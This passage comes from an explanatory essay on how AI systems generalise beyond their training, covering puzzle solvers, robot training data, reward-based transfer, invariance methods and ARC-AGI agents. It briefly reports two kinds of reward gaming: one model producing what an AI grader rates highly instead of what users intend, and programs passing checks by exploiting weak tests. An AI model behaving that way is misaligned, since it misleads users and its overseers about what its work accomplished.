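The task was the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The first 16 symbols gave the starting board, and the rest listed which tile moved at each step, followed by a full stop when the puzzle was solved. A teacher program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in those solutions.

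Bhatia then tested the model on 3,000 new random boards. It made the same moves as the teacher on 2,996 of them, solved two with different moves and failed on two. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

But when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from being solved, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

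Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so the million training boards probably included none. The 3,000 random test boards had about one chance in a thousand of including any. Bhatia would have needed to sample about 300 million random boards to collect 100 that close to solved.

The model had, however, trained on a million examples of how to finish a puzzle, because every solution passes through nearly solved boards. Those boards were never written out, so the model had to work out its position from the starting board and all the moves since. No training sentence had started with a nearly solved board. A solver that kept track of the current board and chose its moves from that alone would probably have succeeded. Pruthi and colleagues found a similar weakness in their small transformers, whose accuracy fell when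 familiar operations appeared at unfamiliar positions.

Bhatia's model shows that near-perfect results on a huge number of unseen cases are compatible with failure on cases that a child could solve. The model is tiny and only handles one puzzle, so its failure does not show that a large model with broad training would make the same kind of mistake.

### Judging research before anyone runs it

An AI system that does research on its own has to decide which projects are worth doing, and there is seldom a quick way to check that decision. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models choose between AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

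People often disagreed too. Four researchers assessed the proposals for each prompt, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, little more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. When Baig and colleagues restricted the test to proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, 92 pairs remained, and estimated agreement was 77%.

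In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Most other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. If 20 models had each guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, so even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of judgement. Differences between models could easily be noise. The gap between 60% and the human score of 77% is less likely to be noise, although the human score is also an estimate. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used too few tokens and could not search the web.

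Fable 5 did better when the two proposals came from different prompts, choosing correctly in 69% of 74 pairs. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answered the same prompt, models' choices depended too much on how well each one addressed it. This suggests the models were using a shortcut, because a proposal can fit its prompt closely and still be poor research. It also suggests that the models have some ability to judge research, and Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap.

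Models do much better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight unpublished research tasks in AI development. In each, the model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the model used the result to plan the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert attempt with less than half the experimental computing (a 2.3-fold reduction, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). These models may know just as much about AI research when they read a proposal as when they plan an experiment. But an experiment returns a result, and Chollet and colleagues' second condition would predict that this helps.

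The same contrast appears in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong and colleagues had six models write more than 90,000 proposals and found that the models matched human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. They scored proposals by their resemblance to published work, so a good idea that no one had yet pursued would also score poorly.

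Disagreement over taste cannot fully explain poor judgement, because some proposals have objective outcomes. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of research ideas and asked models which idea in each pair had performed better on a published benchmark. Models with eight billion parameters and no special training for the task were right 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A score this low suggests that some cue misled the models or that many of their answers were unusable. These models are small, so their score is weak evidence about how the strongest models would do.

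Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people make too much of this divide. In Todd's view, checkability is a matter of degree, so training on tasks with slower or vaguer feedback still works but takes longer. Todd also argues that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on the harder-to-check ones. Research taste is among the few abilities that Todd thinks may be improving more slowly than average. If Todd is right, AI will still progress on tasks that don't meet the second condition, but later.

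### Two readings of jagged intelligence

Researchers call this unevenness jagged intelligence, a term that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used in 2024. The models of late 2026 still show it, even as AI systems solve long-open problems in mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what a user wanted.

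Language models' abilities look jagged partly because people rank tasks by how hard they find them. If Bhatia's boards are ranked by how common their kind was in training, the results are mostly predictable, since the model did well on the common kinds and badly on the rare ones. This is why Chollet and colleagues call "jagged intelligence" an imprecise label. In their view, a model reasons well where its knowledge is good, so the limits of its abilities follow the limits of its knowledge.

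A critic can accept all of this and still say that a general ability is missing. A person who can solve a scrambled board needs no practice on easy ones, because the rules and the goal are the same. Bhatia's training data explain where the model failed, but not why a gap in the data caused failure at all. The two readings differ only in what further training should do. If the problem is a limited number of gaps, training that fills some of them should also help with others. If a general ability is missing, training should help mainly with the cases it covers, and new gaps should keep appearing.

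Current models can succeed at some tasks they have not practised. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model matched human efficiency in unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra also has trouble with what users want, but missing data is a poor explanation for this, because user requests are among the most common inputs that any chatbot's developers prepare it for. Mowshowitz suggests the cause is that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. That would be a fault in the rewards, like the coin at the end of every CoinRun level, and more data with the same rewards would not correct it.

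Gaps in coverage remain the best single explanation for where models fail at proteins and puzzles. As a general theory, though, this explanation is too easy to defend when training data are secret, because anyone can explain a success by assuming that the model trained on relevant material, and a failure by assuming that it didn't. Researchers can test the explanation by measuring coverage separately from performance, as Tu did by counting the known members of each protein family. Outsiders have no comparable measure for most of the work that people give to language models, such as drafting a contract or planning a study.

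## Widening coverage with more varied training

The obvious way to cover missing contexts is to train on more of them. No developer can collect every combination of circumstances, so this works only if training on some contexts also teaches a model to handle others. Sometimes it does, and researchers have begun to measure how much variety is needed and which kinds help.

### A threshold in the range of training tasks

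In most fields, nobody can measure how far a new task is from the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, chose tasks for which that distance is an angle. Each task was a linear rule, which multiplies some numbers by fixed weights and adds the results, such as y = 0.6a − 0.8b for two numbers. The model received a prompt of 50 examples of one rule, with the last answer missing, and had to supply that answer. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model works out the rule from the prompt without changing its parameters.

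In the main experiment, each rule had ten weights that together form an arrow of length one in ten-dimensional space, so every rule is a direction. Goddard and colleagues picked one direction as a pole and trained 12 small transformers, each on rules within a different maximum angle of it, from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. The 180° range includes every direction. They tested each model on rules at all angles from the pole.

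Models with training ranges below about 120° did well on new rules from inside their range and worse on rules outside it. Models with ranges of about 120° or more did about equally well on all rules, even those pointing almost directly away from the pole, some 55° from the nearest training rule. The threshold rose to about 135° when the researchers added random noise to the answers, but stayed near 120° when they changed the number of weights or used two, three or ten layers.

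The threshold means that a model can reach full ability from training data that leaves out some directions, whereas performance could have improved gradually and peaked only when training included every direction. This result goes beyond k-coverage because the models applied a general method and did not just swap familiar parts.

The transformers did better on distant rules than ideal statistical reasoning from the training data would have, because they had not learned that every training rule lay within 120° of the pole. A perfect reasoner who knew this limit would never infer a rule outside it, and would settle for the nearest permitted one. The transformers' accuracy was close to that of least squares, a textbook method that fits weights to examples without assuming anything about the weights' direction. Models trained on narrow ranges did learn their limits, which helped them beat least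 squares on familiar rules when the prompt contained only a few examples.

How much a training range leaves out depends on the number of dimensions. A 120° range contains 75% of all directions in three dimensions but 94% in ten, because most directions in ten dimensions are close to perpendicular to the pole. A 105° range in ten dimensions already contains 78% of directions, yet models trained on it were still specialists. How far the training rules extended from the pole apparently mattered more than the share of directions they covered.

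The number of training rules also mattered. Goddard and colleagues varied it from 4 to 2,048 and found that models trained on too few rules memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the training range. A wide range helped only when training included enough rules from it.

The 120° threshold is specific to this set-up. It was about 135° for a yes-or-no version of the task, and about 60° or 135° for small non-linear rules, depending on how the researchers sampled the weights. Training on varied rules also does not prepare a model for every other kind of change. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed when the input numbers came from a new distribution, or when the new rules were perpendicular to all those in training. Nobody knows how to measure the angle between drafting a contract and planning a study, so developers cannot use the experiment to work out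 how much variety a commercial model needs.

### Training robots in many places

For a robot, adding a context usually means taking equipment to another place. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) examined whether this is worth the effort. People using hand-held grippers recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations, and a robot arm learned to imitate them. The two main tasks were pouring from a bottle and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the researchers trained the robot on demonstrations from up to 32 places, each with its own object, and then tested it in eight new places with new objects.

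Adding more places and objects steadily improved the scores, but adding more demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 place-object pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. Lin and colleagues then applied this approach to folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in about 90% of trials in new places.

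Thirty-two places were enough partly because the part of the network that processes camera images had already been trained on a large, much broader collection of images. When the researchers trained that part from scratch, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03 out of 1. Each trained network also did only one task.

*EgoVerse* (2026), which uses first-person recordings of people, supports the same conclusion. Beyond a certain scale, recording in more scenes improved generalisation more than recording longer in each scene. However, that experiment did not directly measure how well a robot performs.

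For *π0.5* (2025), researchers at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained versions of a model that can do many household tasks, using data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version got the same number of distinct training samples. The researchers tested the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were new to the robots. The tasks were putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and making a bed.

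Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. At 104 locations, the model did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test homes. For these chores, data from enough other homes could replace data from the home where the robot would work.

This depended on the rest of the training data, which came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web. Without that data, both the 104-location version and a version trained in the test homes did much worse. Different sources supplied different kinds of coverage. Removing the web data did not significantly change performance on the four chores, but it made the robot worse at picking out kinds of object absent from its robot data.

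The full model also consistently completed much of each task in three real homes. It still had trouble with some things, such as unfamiliar drawer handles and spills hidden behind the robot's own arm.

### Household robots in 2026

In September 2026 the humanoid robot maker Figure published results from testing its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The Chinese outlet ifanr (爱范儿) gives the count as 237 successes in 420 blind trials in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

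*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), reports that an unfinished task earned no credit and that a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. The homes and objects were new, but the robots had trained on all three chores elsewhere.

The comparison with 9% probably overstates what the recordings contributed, because the weaker version started from random parameters. Figure's previous model had started from a network already trained on images and text, and a version that started the same way might have scored well above 9%. Figure also ran the test itself. Even so, finishing more than half of such chores in unfamiliar homes is a substantial result.

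Physical Intelligence has reported early success with new combinations as well as new places. Its *π0.7* (2026) describes a successor to π0.5 that used unfamiliar kitchen appliances by recombining skills from other tasks. The model also folded laundry with a new type of robot, although the training data included no laundry folding by that robot. The company calls these results the "first signs" of such generalisation.

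### Which kind of variety helps

Varied training helps most when the variety matches what will be new in use. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained the robot model π0.5 further in simulation, rewarding it for picking up household objects. They varied the number of training tasks from 1 to 144 (12 objects, each in 12 scenes). Before this extra training, the model succeeded on about 30% of these tasks.

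Practising a single task improved the robot's performance on that task but made it worse at picking up other objects. Practising many tasks instead raised success by up to 58 percentage points on practised objects in new scenes, and by up to 39 points on objects absent from the practice. The largest gains came from methods that train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to. Training the robot to copy its own successful attempts generalised much less well.

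Korniak and colleagues then varied scenes and objects separately. Practice with one object in as many as 16 scenes helped in new scenes but hardly helped with new objects. Practice with many objects, each in a single scene, helped with both. A new scene mostly changes the camera image, while a new object may need a different grip. Similarity between objects also mattered in the critic-based methods, where practice with a spatula helped more with a knife than practice with a box did.

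A method can also improve on average while getting worse at some tasks. After 144 tasks, the method with the best overall results picked up wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below its rate before the extra practice. On LIBERO, a set of more dissimilar robot tasks, extra practice caused forgetting without comparable gains on new tasks. Variety therefore did not work where the tasks had too little in common. All of these results come from simulation.

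### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers of language models must also choose what their models practise, but the need to check answers automatically limits their options. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, and a program compares its final answer with a stored one. The model receives a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable fields. It warns that an incorrect answer can pass the check, as when a program exploits weak tests. Much of the work people want done falls outside these fields, so the value of this training depends heavily on whether the gains transfer to other kinds of work.

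In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics with checked answers, and another on open-ended chat with rewards from a second model trained to predict human preferences. They compared both with General-Reasoner (Ma and colleagues, 2025), which started from the same base model and was trained on checkable questions from many subjects.

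| Test | Before | Mathematics, checked | Chat, preference model | General-Reasoner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 77.0% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 85.4% |
| Science (GPQA) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 30.3% |

The results suggest that training on mathematics transfers to code, since the code score rose by 24 points even though the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. Conversation also improved, but only to about half the level achieved by training on chat, and science did not improve.

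General-Reasoner, which was trained on additional checkable subjects, did better at science, but it used 230,000 prompts, 46 times as many, and its conversation score was about the same as that of the copy trained on mathematics. When Yin and colleagues used only 5,000 prompts from General-Reasoner's collection, the science score fell to 38.9%. The science test has just 198 questions, so a five-point difference is about ten answers and could easily be due to chance. The gap in conversation is much larger and also appeared on a second test.

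The cause of the transfer is less clear. The copy trained on chat, without any stored answers, gained almost as much in mathematics as the copy trained on mathematics. Most of the gains on checkable tests also appeared with only 1,000 prompts. Practice on that scale can hardly teach a new subject, so it probably draws out abilities that the model acquired in its original training on text. If so, mathematics practice transfers to code partly because the model had already learned from a great deal of code. The gains did go beyond tidier formatting, since the share of mathematics answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%.

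The training method matters as much as the subject. Another copy of the model was trained to imitate 5,000 written mathematics solutions instead of being trained with rewards. Its mathematics score fell to 65.8%. Its science score fell to 10.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its science answers were probably unusable.

These results partly support Todd's view that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. But Yin and colleagues tested models with at most eight billion parameters, and skills may carry over better or worse in much larger models.

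### Training for invariance

A developer can also try to make better use of the contexts already collected. Ordinary training on data from several hospitals, called empirical risk minimisation, treats every image alike. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) writes it as minimising the average of the errors R₁, R₂ and so on, one for each context. A rule that relies on a shortcut can meet this objective if its average error is low.

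Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, favours rules that work in the same way in every training context. In its practical form, the learner chooses the model f that minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + c × (dRₑ(s·f)/ds at s = 1)² ]

The sum runs over the training contexts. The first term is the ordinary error. In the second, s multiplies all of the model's output scores, so raising s makes the model more confident. If a small change in confidence would reduce the error in some context, the error's slope with respect to s is not zero there, and the model incurs a penalty. The constant c sets the size of the penalty.

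Suppose that the ground indicates the right animal in 90% of photographs from one country and 80% from another. A model that judges by the ground should be more confident in the first country than in the second, so it incurs a penalty if it uses the same level of confidence in both. A model that judges by the animal's shape, and is equally reliable in both countries, can avoid this penalty. Keeping the two sets of photographs separate therefore provides evidence against the shortcut that would be lost if they were pooled.

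The idea is sound but has been hard to turn into better results. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven datasets, each with several contexts, and compared nine algorithms under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best results on all seven datasets.

The penalty used in invariant risk minimisation achieved little in later results on coloured digits, a task designed to reward invariance. Each digit has one of two labels, and its colour usually indicates the right label in training but the wrong one in the test. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 21.1% accuracy for ordinary training and 21.5% for invariant risk minimisation. Guessing would score 50%, so both had mostly learned to follow the colour. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, but it did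 no better than ordinary training when the training contexts included the reversed colours.

Part of the difficulty is choosing settings such as c. The best value depends on the new context, for which developers have no labels. If they choose it by accuracy on held-out training images, they will tend to favour the shortcut again. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard an algorithm as incomplete unless it comes with a method for choosing such settings.

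*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that many methods that add a penalty raise the training error so much that performance falls in both familiar and new contexts. It proposes applying the penalty only to the extent that the training error stays at its minimum. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) attribute the differences between methods largely to how they balance training error against model complexity. They recommend ordinary training with a limit on complexity, tuned by leaving out one training context at a time.

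Ordinary training is still not good at handling new contexts. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization* reports that on DomainBed, ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy across the seven datasets, and only 46.1% on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras. So far, collecting better data has improved generalisation more than penalties of this kind have.

### The cost of rare contexts

The robot results give a rough estimate of how much more training data wider coverage would need. With 32 pairs of place and object, the robot scored 0.933 on the mouse task in new places. Lin and colleagues extended the trend in their data and predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. Using 37 times as many pairs would therefore cut the shortfall from a perfect score less than sevenfold, from 0.067 to 0.010. If an untrained robot scores zero, the first 32 pairs raised the score by an average of about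 0.03 each, and the next 1,159 would raise it by about 0.00005 each.

At 50 demonstrations per pair, the larger collection would contain almost 60,000 demonstrations. Four people working at the pace of that one afternoon would need about 19 afternoons to collect them. That is feasible for one task but not for every task in a home. The researchers had not tested the prediction, which extends far beyond their data.

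The return falls in a similar way when some contexts are much rarer than others. Suppose that a system will meet a million contexts, of which the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If training on one context gave no help with any other, coverage would grow like this:

| Contexts in training, most common first | Share of use covered |
|---:|---:|
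| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each row requires ten times as much training as the one above it and adds 16 points. Real systems need less training than this because learning transfers between contexts, which is why a threshold like the one for linear rules would be so valuable.

Recording ordinary use is a slow way to find rare cases. In this example, the context ranked 100,000th turns up about once in 1.4 million uses, so developers have to seek out or construct many of the contexts they want. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* that Figure has decided to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. *RoboCasa365* (2026) describes simulated kitchens with 50 new floor plans copied from American homes listed for sale, which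 researchers combined with different fixtures and textures to produce thousands of scenes.

For reinforcement learning, developers must also build checks, such as stored answers and strict tests. Where no check exists, a preference model can replace it, as it did for chat. But a preference model requires many human judgements and covers only the kinds of request those judgements include.

Generated data can reduce the work of collecting varied training examples. In *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026), two robot models trained only on real recordings succeeded in 7.1% and 16.4% of trials in changed surroundings. The researchers used an image generator to alter the backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting in photographs of the starting scene, and produced new training examples from the altered images. Models trained on these examples performed better, and the researchers did not have to rearrange physical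 rooms to create them. But they had to choose which features to alter, so the method adds little coverage of circumstances they did not foresee.

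## Learning an unfamiliar task after training has ended

Developers cannot train a system on circumstances that nobody foresaw, but the system may still be able to learn about a new task while working on it. Researchers call this test-time adaptation, and it takes four main forms.

| Form | What goes in | What changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | A few solved cases and a new question | The model's internal activity while it reads and writes | An answer |
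| Test-time training | Solved cases, often multiplied by rotating grids or swapping colours | The model's weights (its parameters) | A temporary copy of the model fitted to this task, which then answers |
| Program search | Solved cases and a language for writing programs | The candidate programs | A program that reproduces the solved cases and then runs on the new one |
| Notes, files and tools | The results of an agent's own actions | Text and code stored outside the model | Further actions, guided by the record |

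The small transformers that inferred a linear rule from 50 examples were learning from the prompt. Reasoning models do this too, but they write about the examples at length before they answer. Chollet and colleagues report that on one grid puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which uses more computing on each problem, used 138,000.

Test-time training applies ordinary training to the new task's few solved examples. With three solved grids, a system can hide one example's output, train the network to produce it using the other two examples, and then repeat this for each of the others. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, report that AI systems stayed below 20% on ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 collection of grid puzzles, until 2024. That year, the best open-source entry in the ARC Prize contest reached 53.5% with test-time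 training.

Program search has the advantage of an exact check, because a program either reproduces a solved grid or doesn't. It also doesn't need a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a search without one that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection from 2025, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle.

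An agent that keeps notes and files relies on a harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a model uses a harness to play games whose rules and goals it must discover. Without any change to its weights, the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan its next moves.

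### One puzzle in three rounds

Most of these methods use what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop, which repeatedly turns one program or model into a slightly better one, guided by a feedback signal. Here is an invented puzzle in which each grid contains grey vertical bars, some of which are red in the solved version:

| | Heights of the bars, left to right | Red in the solved grid |
|---|---|---|
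| Example 1 | 4, 2, 3 | First |
| Example 2 | 1, 5, 2 | Second |
| Example 3 | 3, 1, 3 | First and third |
| New grid | 2, 5, 4, 1 | ? |

Suppose a language model proposes rules as short programs, and a harness runs each program on the three examples. The model's first program colours the leftmost bar. This works on example 1 but fails on example 2, where the second bar should be red.

The model then looks for a feature that the red bars in both examples share, and finds that each is the tallest in its grid. Its second program colours the first bar of the greatest height. This reproduces examples 1 and 2 but leaves the third bar in example 3 grey, which shows that the program stops too early. The third program colours every bar of the greatest height and reproduces all three examples. On the new grid, it colours only the second bar.

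The loop ends here because no error remains to correct. But the rule "colour every bar taller than average" also fits all three examples, and on the new grid it would colour the second and third bars. As with the cows on grass, the examples do not determine which rule is right. ARC-AGI allows two attempts at each test grid, so a solver that found both rules could submit both answers.

In an interactive game, a player can make a new observation to decide between rival rules. *Tycho* (2026) reproduces an agent's notes from a game in ARC-AGI-3, the interactive edition of the benchmark. In this game, touching a certain object changed a shape. The agent encoded each shape as a number from 0 to 511, and the pattern on the object as 282. The first contact changed the shape from 179 to 461. Since 179 + 282 = 461, the agent proposed that the object adds its number to the shape's.

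On the next level, the agent predicted that a second contact would give 231 (461 + 282, less 512 because the numbers wrap around). The result was 413, so it rejected addition. It then deliberately touched the object repeatedly and got 371, 466, 493, 174 and 410, which ruled out a short cycle and other fixed rules. It next guessed that rotating a shape would also rotate the shape that follows it. This rule correctly predicted 359 for the next contact. A later check of the game's code confirmed that no arithmetic was involved, so the exact match at the start was a coincidence.

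Extra rounds cost money. Chollet and colleagues verified that a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

### Small networks that start from nothing

A small model without broad training can also use refinement. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million parameters and runs the refinement loop inside the network. It keeps a current answer and a scratch state. In each of up to 16 steps, it updates the scratch state several times using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous scratch state, then uses the result to update the answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

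CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, is far smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random values and trains on a single puzzle, with no other data. Training adjusts the network to describe the puzzle as briefly as possible, using a rule plus corrections for whatever the rule gets wrong. For the coloured bars, "colour the leftmost bar" is a short rule but needs corrections in two examples. A list of every red cell needs no corrections but is long. "Colour every bar of the greatest height" is short and needs no corrections. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each on one consumer graphics card, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

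Knowledge coverage cannot easily explain CompressARC's success, because the network had never trained on any other puzzle. The result is good evidence that a system can sometimes infer a new rule from a few examples with no earlier training. But its designers supplied some knowledge by building the network so that certain changes to a puzzle, such as exchanging two colours, change its answer in the same way. Chollet distinguishes between what is new to a system and what is new to its developer, and by that distinction, part of the preparation was in the design.

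The format also helps, since every puzzle uses small grids, at most ten colours and exact solved examples. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained another small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half and matched the Tiny Recursive Model's score. The training data included the solved examples from both the practice and evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Vakde observes that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the practice set, so the network had to recombine concepts more than discover new ones.

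Both small systems did far worse on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% on it, and Vahdati and colleagues point out that the leading entries needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. They conclude that reasoning still depends on knowledge. That fairly describes the 2025 winners, but CompressARC's results show that reasoning does not depend entirely on knowledge.

### Files of confirmed and rejected rules

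A year later, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. The system ran offline on limited hardware and used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone can download.

Several agents work independently on the grid puzzles, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. A separate refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers.

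In the games, an agent plays a short batch of actions to test a hypothesis about the rules. It records in files which rules it has confirmed, which hypotheses it has ruled out and which scripts it can reuse. A long game produces more text than the model can read at once, but the files remain available when the model can no longer read the earlier text. Recording rejected hypotheses helps because an agent that has forgotten a failed test may run it again. The system did not train any weights on the test games, so everything it learned about a particular game was in its prompt or its files.

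Training may still have mattered. In each of the two tracks, one of the submissions selected for the contest used weights already improved by reinforcement learning. Frieder also had to compress the model heavily to fit the hardware, and attributes the scores to many complementary choices rather than a single decisive component. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati used the same open model in the games contest and scored 34.38 with their best run, so the base model alone cannot explain Frieder's result.

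### The parameter coverage ceiling

Frieder's agents could learn the rules because the games responded to their actions with information that the model's weights did not contain. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that models can handle some inputs only with outside resources of this kind. They claim that any method that responds to a distribution shift by adjusting the model, either before or during use, has a "parameter coverage ceiling".

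Let Θ be the set of parameter settings that any practical adjustment could reach from the current model, and let ε be the largest acceptable error. The inputs within reach are

{x : some setting in Θ has an expected error on x of at most ε}

Wang and colleagues claim that two kinds of practically important inputs lie outside this set, even if Θ is defined broadly. The first kind requires information that the model lacks, such as yesterday's news or the contents of a private document. The second requires exact computation that no reachable setting can perform, such as multiplying very long numbers.

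They call their proof an "argument sketch", and they make a separate assumption for each class. For missing information, they assume that the data available during use, such as unlabelled inputs, do not contain the missing fact, so an update based on those data cannot add it. For exact computation, they assume that finite networks trained in standard ways will keep failing beyond a modest scale. The evidence for this is experiments in which such networks failed and theoretical results on their limits.

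An agent can handle inputs beyond the ceiling set by its parameters when a search engine, a calculator or a person supplies something the parameters cannot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is true by definition. Their more substantial arguments for agents concern how a system should use such resources. It must diagnose what is missing before it chooses a response, since a question about yesterday's news needs a search and a 20-digit multiplication needs a calculator. If several things are missing, the system can separate them and handle each in turn. It also needs to check its output, because language models often give wrong answers fluently and without warning.

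A system is agentic in their sense only if it diagnoses the shift, chooses among several responses, can use something outside the model, and checks the result and tries again if necessary. At least one of the available responses must update parameters. A strict reading would exclude Frieder's agents, because their weights did not change in response to the games.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that information is missing. If developers collect a document that contains the missing fact and train the model on it, training can reach a parameter setting that gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues reply that such training is slow and cannot cover what happens after it ends. This is a good practical reason to look facts up, but it depends on how quickly developers can update a model, not on what parameters can represent. The argument about missing information also does not apply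 to puzzles like the coloured bars, because their solved examples already supply the evidence a solver needs.

One of the seven objections Wang and colleagues answer is that larger models will close the gaps by themselves. They accept that scale improves performance on many unfamiliar inputs, but reply that no amount of it can give a model information about what happened after its training ended. This reply is convincing for missing information but weaker for computation, since a model can carry out longer calculations by writing down intermediate steps, as the experiments with recursive models showed. Wang and colleagues count that as an agentic strategy, so part of the disagreement is about terminology.

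A harder objection to answer, which they partly concede, is that agents introduce their own failures. A search can return the wrong document, a tool can give a wrong result, and errors can build up over many steps. They respond that people can inspect a retrieved document or a tool's output, whereas a wrong answer from a model alone leaves little to examine. But a failure that is easy to inspect can still do harm. Investigators could trace the wrong answer that remote staff gave the Waymo car in Austin, but by then the car had passed the school bus.

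They also fully concede the objection that agents do not make the older methods redundant. The choice of training data shapes a model before any agent uses it, and an agent cannot later reproduce every effect of that choice.

### Where adaptation breaks

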